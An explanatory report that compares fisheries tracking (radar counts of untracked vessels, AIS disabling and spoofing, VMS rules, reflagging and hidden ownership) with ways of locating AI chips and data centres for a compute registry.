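Paolo and colleagues found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessels. The narrow range for fishing vessels is a little misleading because it comes from recalculating the result under two assumptions about how common fishing vessels are among all ships, and leaves out most other sources of error. The missed small boats alone could put the true figure outside that range.

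Much of the untracked fishing took place around South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa. Off Bangladesh almost no vessel broadcast its position, yet radar showed boats following the underwater canyons that spread from the Ganges Delta. Europe and Asia appear to have similar amounts of fishing in AIS data alone, but in the radar count Asia had 70 per cent of all fishing vessels, and China's EEZ alone had nearly 30 per cent. The bias is just as large in the Mediterranean, where AIS shows more than ten times as many fishing hours in European waters as in African waters, while the radar counts for the two sides were fairly balanced. Anyone who used AIS to decide where to send patrols would therefore have sent them to the countries whose fleets were already the most visible.

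Between 2017 and 2019, the densest fishing in the world was off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, with about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. Hardly any of it appeared in public tracking data. The number of boats peaked each May, during China's closed season, and fell by 85 per cent when North Korea shut its borders during the pandemic. This pattern suggests that Chinese boats were moving into North Korean waters, but it does not prove that they were fishing illegally, because radar images do not show a vessel's flag or licence.

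An untracked vessel may be lawful. It may be exempt from AIS or report to its government through VMS instead. Satellites also lose AIS signals in crowded waters, and some governments restrict data from receivers on their coasts. Some crews switch AIS off to hide what they are doing, and a radar image doesn't distinguish their vessels from other untracked ones. The team detected more than five untracked fishing vessels a week in the Galápagos Marine Reserve and more than 20 a week in Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. Patrols could use these detections to decide where to look, but officials would still have to find out who was there and what they were allowed to do.

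### Longliners on the open ocean

Sentinel-1 covers little of the high seas, where tuna fleets fish with longlines (lines carrying many baited hooks). For *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (2022), Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues bought a Canadian satellite's images of two such areas. Nine images covered the Pacific between French Polynesia and Kiribati, and 15 covered the Indian Ocean north of Madagascar. All were taken between August 2019 and January 2020. The images showed 493 vessels, 102 of which matched no AIS signal.

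This study corrected its totals for missed ships, which the later coastal study did not do. The radar detected vessels 60 metres long more than 90 per cent of the time, but vessels 20 metres long only about 20 per cent of the time, so each detection of a 20-metre vessel represents about five real ones. After allowing for errors in the estimated lengths, the researchers raised the number of untracked vessels from 88 to about 172 in the Indian Ocean images and from 14 to about 19 in the Pacific images. These were 32 to 40 per cent of the fishing vessels in the Indian Ocean area and 10 to 12 per cent of those in the Pacific area. A count without this correction can be far too low where boats are small.

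Almost none of the vessels in the study's Pacific images were in the national waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati, and the Indian Ocean images showed none in the northern waters of Réunion. AIS had shown no fishing there either, so Kroodsma and colleagues concluded that no large hidden fleet was operating in those zones. A tracking system alone cannot establish this, because an empty map could mean that no one is fishing or that no one is broadcasting. Still, 24 images over a few months cannot rule out a fleet that comes at another time of year.

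The radar count showed how many ships were missing from AIS, and the researchers then used a register to work out whose they might be. On the Indian Ocean tuna commission's list of authorised vessels, 39 per cent of those from the Seychelles and 38 per cent of those from Taiwan did not appear in AIS data. Those two fleets did about 90 per cent of the fishing in the area, so all the untracked ships could plausibly have been theirs. The researchers knew of no Seychelles or Taiwanese rule that required AIS at the time, so the ships may have been authorised vessels with no obligation to use it.

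Such counts could become routine, since the team estimated that about 70 well-chosen images a week would cover half of the world's longline fishing. In 2025 Global Fishing Watch also added optical imagery, which records reflected sunlight like an ordinary photograph. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites take optical images with 10-metre pixels, half as wide as those of Sentinel-1, which should make smaller boats easier to detect. Clouds and darkness block the view, so optical images can only supplement a radar count.

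### How Epoch AI finds and measures a data centre

Data centres are easier to photograph than ships because they stay in one place. But no one has yet published a sweep of the world's buildings comparable to the radar sweep of its coasts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the research organisation starts from leads such as company announcements, news reports and existing databases. When The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings and recognised the design from an Amazon data centre in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when a search for one of Meta's sites in Ohio turned up others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

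Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, where it appears as rows of boxes or towers with fans on top. Backup generators stand in lines along the walls, and an electrical substation is nearby. Permits provide details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American operator normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often gives the number and power of the generators, the address and the owner's name.

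The researchers then estimate how many chips the site could run. From manufacturers' specifications they know roughly how much heat a cooling unit can remove, given the number and size of its fans. The calculation has two steps:

- power for computing equipment = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat
- number of chips = power for computing equipment ÷ (power of one chip × an allowance for the rest of the server and network)

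One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow in a permit. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of it, but this is not an independent test because they had adjusted the model using those same figures. They expect four out of five estimates of a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An early estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin came out at an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

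The second step is weaker because nobody can see the chips. If the operator has not disclosed the chip model, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was buying around the time the building opened. A half-empty hall with all its cooling installed would look the same as a full one. A registry could therefore use satellite images to find an undeclared building or an implausible declaration, but not to confirm that a declared 50,000 chips are all inside.

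Imagery is most persuasive when it can be checked against a specific claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. In both cases the analysts already knew the address, and the Federation considers optical imagery poorly suited to finding data centres whose location is unknown.

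Unlike inspectors, satellites don't need the host country's permission. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The report estimates the site's AI computing capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. A government that refused to join a registry could not stop outsiders from counting its largest sites, although the outsiders would have fewer permits and company statements to check the images against.

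### What share of AI chips researchers can locate

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory collected the main coverage figures in *How to Catch a GPU*. They reported that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 per cent) to an owner and had located about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total, in identified facilities. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to an owner, 1.12 million belonged to unspecified owners in China and the other 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

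Epoch AI measures the 20.2 million in H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses other chips' computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s. Newer chips are more powerful than an H100 and some others are weaker, so 20.2 million is not the number of chips an inspector would count. The 15 per cent is older than the 20.2 million total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in 13 American data centres when the world total was roughly 15 million.

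Coverage has risen quickly since then. By the end of March 2026 Epoch AI had located 5.2 million H100-equivalents, or 26 per cent of the 20.2 million sold up to the end of 2025. Coverage reached 44 per cent across 86 sites in September, and 46 per cent on 3 December. A small group without inspectors or legal powers tripled its coverage in 13 months, even as the world's stock of chips grew. The latest figure is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent, because both the capacity of the sites and the world total are estimates.

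The figure of 15.7 million chips "traced to an owner" is also less exact than it sounds, because nobody followed the chips to their buyers. According to its *AI Chip Owners* page, Epoch AI estimates total sales from the chip companies' revenue and divides them among buyers with a statistical model. Nvidia, for instance, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among the large cloud companies. The resulting estimates are useful for comparing Google with Microsoft, but they do not identify the owner of any particular chip.

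Ownership data do not show where a chip is or who uses it. A chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's, and an American company's chip may be in Malaysia. The estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips. They should still be in the world total, because the manufacturer was paid for them, so the model must have assigned them to another owner. Five American firms own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so a registry could replace most of these estimates with reports from very few companies.

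Much of the 54 per cent of computing power that Epoch AI had not located by December 2026 is probably in ordinary data centres that the researchers have not reached, because they looked first for the largest sites and mostly in the United States. The figure is therefore not a measure of hidden chips. It also differs from the 72 to 76 per cent of fishing vessels that were untracked, which radar had detected but which lacked a public signal to identify them. The unlocated chips appear in sales figures, but nobody has found the buildings that house them. Fisheries researchers need satellites to count vessels, whereas sales records already give an approximate total for chips.

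### Small boats and small data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three problems. Officials must stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keep new chips from going to unmonitored places, and find the existing chips that nobody has declared. The researchers expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first if violations come to need less computing power, because small facilities look like other buildings. If officials could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only once, when the agreement began. Each year without a register adds to the number of chips they would have to search for.

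The difficulty depends mainly on cooling equipment, as the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected show:

| H100-equivalents in the facility | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
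| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. A 0.1-megawatt facility fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records don't reliably distinguish data centres from other customers, many of which also draw a steady load day and night. In the United States alone, officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use far more than 10 megawatts.

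The 10-megawatt limit rests on one test, in which Joshua Clymer used software to classify buildings in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed four smaller ones, between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit may also be too optimistic. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch AI, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

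Recognising a data centre in a photograph is also easier than finding one in a whole country. If software examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. This difficulty may explain why Epoch AI says it could be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, a size ten times the limit in Clymer's test. All these figures assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner were, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out an undetected facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

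Fisheries regulators face the same problem with small boats, because the boats exempt from tracking rules are also the ones satellite radar is most likely to miss. Paolo and colleagues note that many industrial fishing vessels are only 10 to 20 metres long. Requiring trackers on smaller boats would bring more of these vessels into the system, but officials would struggle to check compliance by satellite.

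The thresholds proposed for a compute registry differ greatly in how easily satellites could find the sites they cover. Executive Order 14110 would have applied to clusters of about 100,000 H100s, which draw around 100 megawatts, and researchers can usually find sites of that size if nobody disguises them. The one-megawatt threshold in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is a tenth of the smallest size that Clymer's software could reliably recognise. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s is more than 600 times smaller than that size, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, inspections and informants. Companies can also spread large training runs over many small sites, so they might not need a building that satellites can identify.

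## Tracking signals that are switched off or falsified

Satellite images can reveal a ship that sends no tracking signal, but they cannot show why it sends none. Other researchers have studied the signals to work out which ships stopped transmitting on purpose and which reported positions are false. A registry that relied on signals from AI chips would have to answer the same questions.

### Telling a disabled transmitter from a lost signal

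Many gaps in AIS data are innocent. Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems*, blame crowded radio channels and poor equipment as well as crews who switch their transmitters off. They fitted a statistical model to a month of data from more than 400 vessels in the Arafura Sea, north of Australia. The model estimates p, the chance of receiving at least one signal from a ship in an hour at a given place on a given day. The team then calculated the probability of a gap of L hours as

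p(1 − p)^L.

Where p is 0.9, a three-hour gap has a probability of about 0.001 and looks suspicious. Where p is 0.1, the same gap has a probability of about 0.07 and means little. The team also compared each gap with the vessel's own average, so that a ship with a bad transmitter would not constantly look suspicious. But if a crew often switches off its transmitter, its gaps look normal for that ship. *AIS Data-Driven Maritime Monitoring Based on Transformer* (2025), a review, describes a newer neural network that similarly predicts whether a message should have arrived and alerts an operator if none did.

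The first global count of deliberate disabling comes from Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*. They started with 3.7 billion AIS messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019, and ignored every gap they could not classify with confidence. A gap counted as deliberate only if it met all these conditions:

- The vessel was more than 50 nautical miles from shore, away from crowded coastal waters.
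- Satellites normally received more than 10 positions per vessel per day in that area.
- The gap lasted at least 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies a lot over shorter periods.
- Satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before the gap.

The conditions identify transmitters that were working well and then fell silent for half a day where reception was good. The team tested them on labelled gaps from another satellite company's data. The conditions wrongly flagged 3.72 per cent of the gaps that were not deliberate, and 86 per cent of all the gaps they flagged were deliberate. They also miss short gaps and all gaps near the coast, so the count leaves out some deliberate disabling.

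Welch and colleagues found 55,368 suspected events. More than 40 per cent of the vessels in these waters had at least one, but the events hid only 3.2 to 6 per cent of fishing vessels' activity. The 6 per cent figure, about 4.9 million hours, counts every gap in full, while the 3.2 per cent figure counts at most two weeks of each.

### Where crews switched off, and why

Four areas accounted for more than 40 per cent of the hidden hours: the waters beside Argentina's EEZ (16 per cent), the Northwest Pacific (13 per cent), the waters beside West African EEZs (8 per cent) and those near Alaska (3 per cent). To investigate motives, the team trained a model to distinguish places where vessels disabled AIS from places where they fished with it on, then ranked the features that were most useful for telling the two apart.

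| Vessel type | Share of activity hidden | Strongest predictor of disabling |
|---|---|---|
| Tuna purse seiners | 10.7 to 20.6 per cent | Nearby pirate attacks |
| Squid vessels | 5.0 to 7.2 per cent | Refrigerated carriers waiting nearby |
| Trawlers | 3.5 to 5.0 per cent | Water rich in plankton |
| Drifting longliners | 2.0 to 4.6 per cent | Distance from shore |

The presence of carriers was the strongest predictor of AIS disabling across all vessel types together. More than half of the squid vessels' gaps happened close enough to a waiting carrier for a transfer. Disabling also peaked at or just beyond 200 nautical miles, where most EEZs end, and more than 96 per cent of the disabling events beside an EEZ were beside a foreign one. Some of these crews were probably hiding illegal fishing. The *Oyang 77* disabled its AIS nine times beside Argentina's EEZ before the Argentine coast guard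 caught it and it faced charges of fishing illegally inside the zone.

Other crews had lawful reasons. Purse seiners often switched off AIS near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea, where pirates could use it to find them. Trawlers switched it off over productive water, probably to hide good fishing grounds from rivals. Even a transfer of catch during a gap can be legal. One vessel switched off its main AIS but left a tracker broadcasting on its fishing gear, which revealed a meeting with a carrier. Both ships had permission for the transfer. The model compares places, so it cannot show why any particular crew switched off AIS.

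American trawlers caused the hot spot near Alaska. Switching off AIS hid them from public maps and competitors, but the US authorities could still follow them on VMS, which crews cannot legally switch off and competitors cannot receive. The fleets off Argentina and West Africa mostly came from distant countries, and the coastal authorities probably had no access to their VMS data, so switching off AIS could hide these ships from the authorities as well.

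### Why 6 per cent and 75 per cent do not conflict

Using radar, Paolo and colleagues found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels were untracked, more than ten times the share of activity that Welch and colleagues found hidden. The two studies measured different things. Radar detects even ships that have never carried AIS, and the images mostly covered coastal waters. Welch and colleagues studied only AIS-using vessels far from shore, and counted only the time that crews hid on purpose.

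Suppose 100 vessels are fishing and 25 of them use AIS. If each of the 25 has it switched off 6 per cent of the time, an average of 1.5 will not be broadcasting at any moment. A satellite would find an average of 76.5 untracked vessels, of which 75 never broadcast.

The vessels that never broadcast may also be the more important ones for enforcement. Of the few hundred on the international list of illegal fishing vessels, only a handful broadcast AIS in 2020 and 2021, according to Kroodsma and colleagues. Rules against disabling AIS do little about ships that never joined the system. Location checks on AI chips would likewise miss any chip that nobody enrolled.

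Even among vessels that use AIS, most of the time missing from their tracks can have innocent causes. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) found that gaps of every kind hid 6 to 19 per cent of fishing activity in that region. Deliberate disabling caused only 11 to 16 per cent of that hidden activity, and poor satellite coverage and other technical problems caused the rest.

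### False positions and shared identities

Spoofing, the sending of a false position or identity, can be harder to notice than silence because the ship still appears on the map. Some cases can be detected by comparing a ship's reported speed with the speed implied by its successive positions. *A Hybrid Framework for Maritime Surveillance* gives the example of a vessel that reported 3.2 knots while its positions implied 92 knots. Each AIS unit also broadcasts an identity number called an MMSI, and two ships that use the same number look like one ship zigzagging impossibly between them. The *North Pacific and Arctic marine traffic dataset (2015–2020)* reports several such pairs and notes that the cause can be accidental.

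A smooth false track passes these tests, so analysts need evidence that the ship does not control. The trade news site SeafoodSource reported that the Russian tanker *Kapitan Schemilkin* broadcast false positions during at least two periods from the start of 2022. Radar images taken at those times showed no ship at the broadcast positions. The track also lacked the normal small changes in speed and course, and the antennas that received the signals were too far from those positions to have picked up signals sent from there. Bjorn Bergman of the non-profit SkyTruth, who spotted the case, argued that false signals just draw attention to a ship, but this is true only where someone has an independent record to compare with the signals.

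A ship may also broadcast a false position through no fault of its crew, because a transmitter on land can imitate GPS satellites and mislead the receivers on every ship nearby. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched for signs of this in data from more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. Their software flagged positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and jumps of more than 5 kilometres from the expected course. It then looked for places where many unrelated ships had the same problem at once.

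They found 31 hot spots, 22 of them with strong evidence of GPS spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground several months later after the same kind of interference. To test for false alarms, the team ran the software on 22 of the world's busiest ports where no spoofing had been reported. It flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of vessels in the typical port and no more than 1 per cent in any port.

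If a ship's position is wrong while nearby ships' positions are normal, its crew is more likely to be responsible. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 vessels under international sanctions, mostly oil tankers, that had probably falsified their own positions. The lower figure counts only vessels with at least half an hour of mostly impossible positions, while the upper figure includes any vessel with a single one. The researchers explain that a tanker would falsify its position instead of going silent because insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign, and even a tanker in sanctioned trade needs insurance and somewhere to unload. Penalties for silence can therefore lead evaders to send false signals.

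*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) describes another detector, which had more trouble with false alarms. It flagged possible spoofing only when at least two ships appeared to jump from the same area, typically 10 kilometres in radius, to almost exactly the same spot. It found recurring interference in the Baltic and Black Seas, but it also flagged ships around Amsterdam day after day. The researchers suspect faulty data there, including an error that makes ships seem to jump back to the port they left. They conclude that AIS data alone can suggest spoofing but not prove it.

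A third approach tests the radio instead of the message. Small flaws in each transmitter's electronics slightly distort its signal, even when the message is falsified. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, recorded ships in the Bosphorus strait and tried to recognise their transmitters at least ten days later. The method detected 88.8 per cent of unknown transmitters and wrongly flagged 5.3 per cent of genuine ones. Because the signals had changed between recordings, it would have wrongly flagged 20.9 per cent without a new alarm threshold.

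Even the better rate would cause problems in daily use. If one ship in 1,000 were an impostor, checking all of them would produce about 53 false alarms and still leave an 11 per cent chance of missing the impostor. The test also identifies only the transmitter, so a ship that sent a false position from its own radio would pass.

### Tampering with VMS units

Published figures do not show how often crews tamper with VMS units. Governments keep the data confidential, and the cases that become public tend to involve missing or silent units. NOAA's *Civil Administrative Enforcement Actions for January 2024* (2024), from the US agency that polices federal fisheries, lists a proposed $16,000 penalty in Alaska for operating without a working unit. NOAA's *Civil Administrative Enforcement Actions for April 2025* lists a written warning for permit and VMS violations. Both were charges the accused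 could contest, and neither mentions tampering. Atuna's *WCPO ‘Operation Tui Moana’ Identifies Two IUU Boats* (2026) reports that a three-week Pacific patrol in May 2026 checked more than 200 boats and led to two apprehensions, with VMS non-reporting among the suspected infringements.

Regulators rely on seals and audits to find tampering. The WCPFC's *Standards, Specifications and Procedures (SSP) for the Fishing Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026) require a physical barrier that keeps people out of the tracking unit's processor. Auditors measure how accurate the unit's positions are and how long they take to arrive, and check its connections and power supply. If a captain refuses to let inspectors see the unit and then ignores an order to comply, the flag State must send the vessel to port.

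The WCPFC's *Annual Report on the Commission Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026) lists 1,503 vessels that fished beyond their national waters in 2025, of which 392 had no audit report for their tracking units dated 2011 or later. The 2025 edition gave 752 out of 2,094 for the previous year. Missing data explain much of the apparent improvement. Taiwan's fleet made up 274 of the 752, but Taiwan had reported on the activity of only 10 of its 550 vessels when the WCPFC compiled the later figure. With so many units unchecked, the small number of proven tampering cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare.

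Under the rules, the WCPFC also checks the GPS position reported by units that use the Argos satellite system against a position that Argos calculates independently. But the commission phased out four Argos models by January 2024, and Argos was not among the channels that vessels were using in May 2026, so the check now seems to cover few vessels, if any.

### What happens when a vessel goes silent

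The WCPFC's rules for the high seas set out what must happen when a VMS signal stops:

- After two missed reports in a row, a daily email alerts the flag State, and the secretariat tries to restore the connection. The emails began in June 2025.
- If the secretariat fails, the flag State tells the captain to report the vessel's position manually every six hours.
- If automatic reports have not resumed after 30 days, the flag State must order the vessel to stop fishing, stow its gear and return to port. In exceptional circumstances it can allow another 15 days, with manual reports every four hours.
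- The vessel can fish on the high seas again only after the secretariat confirms that the unit works.

Manual reporting lets a crew keep working while it waits for a repair, but for up to 30 days the authorities must rely solely on the captain's reports of the ship's position. Between January 2024 and July 2025, 81 vessels filed manual reports, about 4 per cent of those in the system. The WCPFC (2018) barred purse seiners from relying on manual reports during seasonal bans on fishing around floating devices, when crews would have especially much to gain from reporting a false position.

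Most investigations of VMS violations end with the flag State reporting no infraction. Many gaps in reporting are probably innocent. Technicians set up some units to report their position only on request. Data transfers from one satellite company sometimes time out, which makes a working unit appear to have stopped reporting. In July 2025 the share of positions that arrived on time fell to 72 per cent, from 96 per cent in June, and the WCPFC thinks a data-processing fault was the likely reason. But flag States investigate their own vessels, so these findings could also reflect leniency.

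### Rules for a chip that stops responding

A chip registry needs a similar timetable, with a named official responsible for each step. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act makes reporting failed checks optional, so a chip could stop sending its signal without any consequence. A stricter rule might give the owner a week to restore the signal and a month to prove by inspection that the chip is still there. If the owner did neither, the manufacturer could refuse to sell it more chips. The manufacturer could do this without a government's help, whereas the WCPFC depends on the flag State to recall a ship.

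The timetable should allow for innocent failures. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips missed each daily check, the registry would get 1,000 alerts a day. Officials could sort them by comparing each chip with its neighbours, as Raymaker and colleagues did with ships. When a whole data centre goes silent for an hour, the likely cause is a network fault. A few servers that stay silent while others in the room respond are more suspicious, although they may just be broken. Officials can also wait longer than they would for a ship, which can cross into another country's waters within hours, because someone who diverts an installed chip has to remove it, transport it and install it elsewhere.

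Stricter penalties for missing signals would give smugglers more reason to falsify a chip's location, as sanctioned tankers do with theirs. A chip's cryptographic key would not prevent this, because it identifies the chip but not its location. The registry therefore needs evidence the owner doesn't control, such as signal timings measured by someone else's servers or an inspector's visit. Engineering tests show how well the timing method resists deception. If a signal fails, officials could accept the owner's signed statement for a short time, as they would a captain's manual report, but they should not do so if the owner is already under suspicion.

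## Flags of convenience and hidden owners

When a vessel stops transmitting, the WCPFC's procedure ends with an order from the flag State, so the procedure depends on which flag the owner has chosen. Owners can change flags, and they can hold a ship through a shell company. Researchers have used registration records to work out how often owners do this and who they are.

### Ships that change flags

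*Tracking elusive and shifting identities of the global fishing fleet* (Park, Van Osdel and colleagues, 2023) combined a decade of AIS positions with entries from more than 40 public registers. A ship's name may be spelled differently on a register and in its broadcasts, so the team matched names with software that scores how similar two words are. This produced a history of identities and movements for about 35,000 vessels, including roughly 2,000 support ships such as refrigerated carriers.

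Vessels that were potentially unauthorised or internationally unregulated did about 17 per cent of the fishing on the high seas. The team called a vessel potentially unauthorised if it fished in an RFMO's area without appearing on a public list of authorised vessels, and internationally unregulated if it fished outside the areas RFMOs control. Park explains in Global Fishing Watch's *New Fusion of Global Datasets Advances Understanding of Vessel Identity and Activity* that the public lists may be incomplete or out of date. Some of these vessels may have had permission that outsiders could not see, and others may have held a national licence for waters without international rules. The 17 per cent is better read as fishing that the public cannot confirm as authorised than as illegal fishing. It also excludes vessels without AIS.

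The team also traced reflagging, the transfer of a vessel from one country's register to another's. Reflagging involved 116 States, but 20 accounted for about 80 per cent of cases, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Research Helps Unmask Shifting Vessel Identities in the Global Fishing Fleet*. The science magazine Eos lists Panama, Russia, Kiribati, Norway and Liberia as the States most often involved. Norway's presence on the list is a reminder that a change of flag can be an ordinary business decision.

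Most reflagging took place in a few ports, especially Las Palmas, Busan, Zhoushan and Kaohsiung. Global Fishing Watch's *Scientific study fuses multiple data sources to advance global understanding* notes that a ship can change flags without entering a port in either the old or the new flag State, so neither country necessarily sees it. Fleets with a lot of reflagging were over five times more likely to consist of foreign-owned vessels, but this association does not show why owners reflag. Dyhia Belhabib, a fisheries researcher at Ecotrust Canada, suggests in ADF Magazine's *New study tracks foreign ownership of fishing vessels* (2023) that owners who reflag in port may be using a legal loophole for an administrative or economic benefit rather than trying to evade anyone.

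A blacklist of countries would be a crude response. The best-known list of flags of convenience, from a union body called the International Transport Workers' Federation, names 35 countries, according to *Threats of Longline Fishing to Global Albatross Diversity*. For *Revealing global risks of labor abuse and illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing*, Selig, Nakayama and colleagues (2022) asked experts to rate ports for the risk of illegal fishing, then examined which vessels ended their trips in the risky ones. In one group of high-risk flags, those of countries with poor control of corruption, 40 per cent were not on the federation's list.

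### How toothfish poachers chose weaker flags

The best record of how owners respond to tighter enforcement comes from the Southern Ocean. Toothfish caught there are so valuable that traders call them "white gold", and in the mid-1990s the illegal catch was several times the licensed one. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), the region's treaty body, spent the next 15 years trying to stop the illegal fishing. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* (Österblom, Sumaila and colleagues, 2010) collects public records of 147 incidents involving 72 vessels suspected of illegal fishing or supporting it.

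| Period | Incidents | Vessels | Most common flags (share of incidents with a known flag) | Changes of name or flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 39 | 31 | Argentina (24%), Belize (21%), Chile (16%) | 1 |
| 2000–2004 | 41 | 30 | Uruguay (23%), Russia (13%) | 5 |
| 2005–2009 | 67 | 26 | Togo (38%), Equatorial Guinea (23%) | 26 |

Argentina, Chile, Uruguay and Russia belonged to CCAMLR, and members mostly struck caught vessels off their registers. Owners then reflagged their vessels in countries outside the treaty. When CCAMLR's members put diplomatic pressure on those countries, owners reflagged again, in countries whose governments rarely responded. In the curve that Österblom and colleagues fitted to the yearly figures, members' flags fall from more than half of incidents in 1995 to about 7 per cent in 2009, though the curve explains only a third of the variation between years. The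 flag States' average score for quality of government fell much more steadily. Their scores for political stability fell more slowly, so the owners apparently preferred countries that were weakly governed but peaceful.

These are shares of incidents, not of ships. Patrols saw 62 per cent of the vessels more than once in the last period, compared with 23 per cent in the first, so repeated sightings of a few ships could account for much of Togo's share.

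Illegal catch nevertheless fell substantially by 2009. Patrols drove vessels out of British, French and Australian waters. Port Louis in Mauritius and Walvis Bay in Namibia, which had received 92 per cent of known illegal landings in the first period, eventually closed to them. CCAMLR also introduced certificates for legally caught toothfish. The effects of these measures are hard to separate, but none relied on the poachers' flag States. By the end, no active poacher flew a member's flag, which left CCAMLR with little power over those who remained. Österblom and colleagues could not tell whether the missing vessels had stopped fishing illegally or gone elsewhere.

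### Who owns the refrigerated carriers

A flag identifies the government responsible for a ship, but not the person who profits from it. *Who owns reefer vessels?* (Bengtsson, Jouffray and colleagues, 2024) traced 569 refrigerated carriers (reefers) active between 2017 and 2022 to 324 beneficial owners. Owners in Russia controlled 26 per cent of the ships and owners in China 20 per cent. The largest owner, a Greek group controlled by the Laskaridis family, had 46 ships.

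Grouping the carriers by flag would have given a very different picture of who owns them. Panama's flag flew on 189 carriers, but only one owner was based in Panama, and its one ship flew the flag of Togo. None of the 48 Greek-owned carriers used the Greek flag. Russian owners, by contrast, used the Russian flag for about 90 per cent of their ships.

The owner's name on a register is often no more informative than the flag. Bengtsson and colleagues cite a study of world shipping in 2020 in which 90 per cent of registered owners were companies with a single ship. Such a company has no other assets to seize, and its owner can abandon it along with the vessel. The team identified the owners behind these companies for all but 16 of the ships they studied, mainly through Lloyd's List Intelligence, a paid database. Ownership is therefore less secret than public registers suggest, although outsiders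 cannot easily check the database's entries. The database also counts corporate groups as beneficial owners, so an entry may not name a person.

### The STS-50

One ship's history includes nearly all of these methods. A Japanese yard built it in 1985 as a tuna longliner, and it fished legally for years. *Vessel Details*, its entry in an online list of blacklisted vessels, records six flags: Japan, Namibia, the Philippines, South Korea, Cambodia and Togo. The ship passed through four owners in September 2008. By 2015 it was named the *Andrey Dolgov* and had a Cambodian flag and an owner in Belize called Red Star.

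Chinese officials caught the crew trying to unload illegal toothfish in 2016, and CCAMLR blacklisted the ship that October. Mauritius then refused it entry. According to Stop Illegal Fishing's *Regional and international cooperation nets illegal fishing vessel* (2018), the operators used forged documents to get a flag from Togo, whose register was run from Greece by a private company. Togo struck the ship off within months, but the crew kept claiming the Togolese flag. China detained the ship, by then using the name *Ayda*, in October 2017, but it fled the same day.

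The ship arrived in Madagascar in February 2018 as the *STS-50*. The captain gave a false IMO number, but a routine port check identified the ship anyway, and Madagascar warned its neighbours. Officers in Mozambique found fishing gear on board, brought the ship to Maputo and confiscated its papers and the crew's passports, but it left without the documents.

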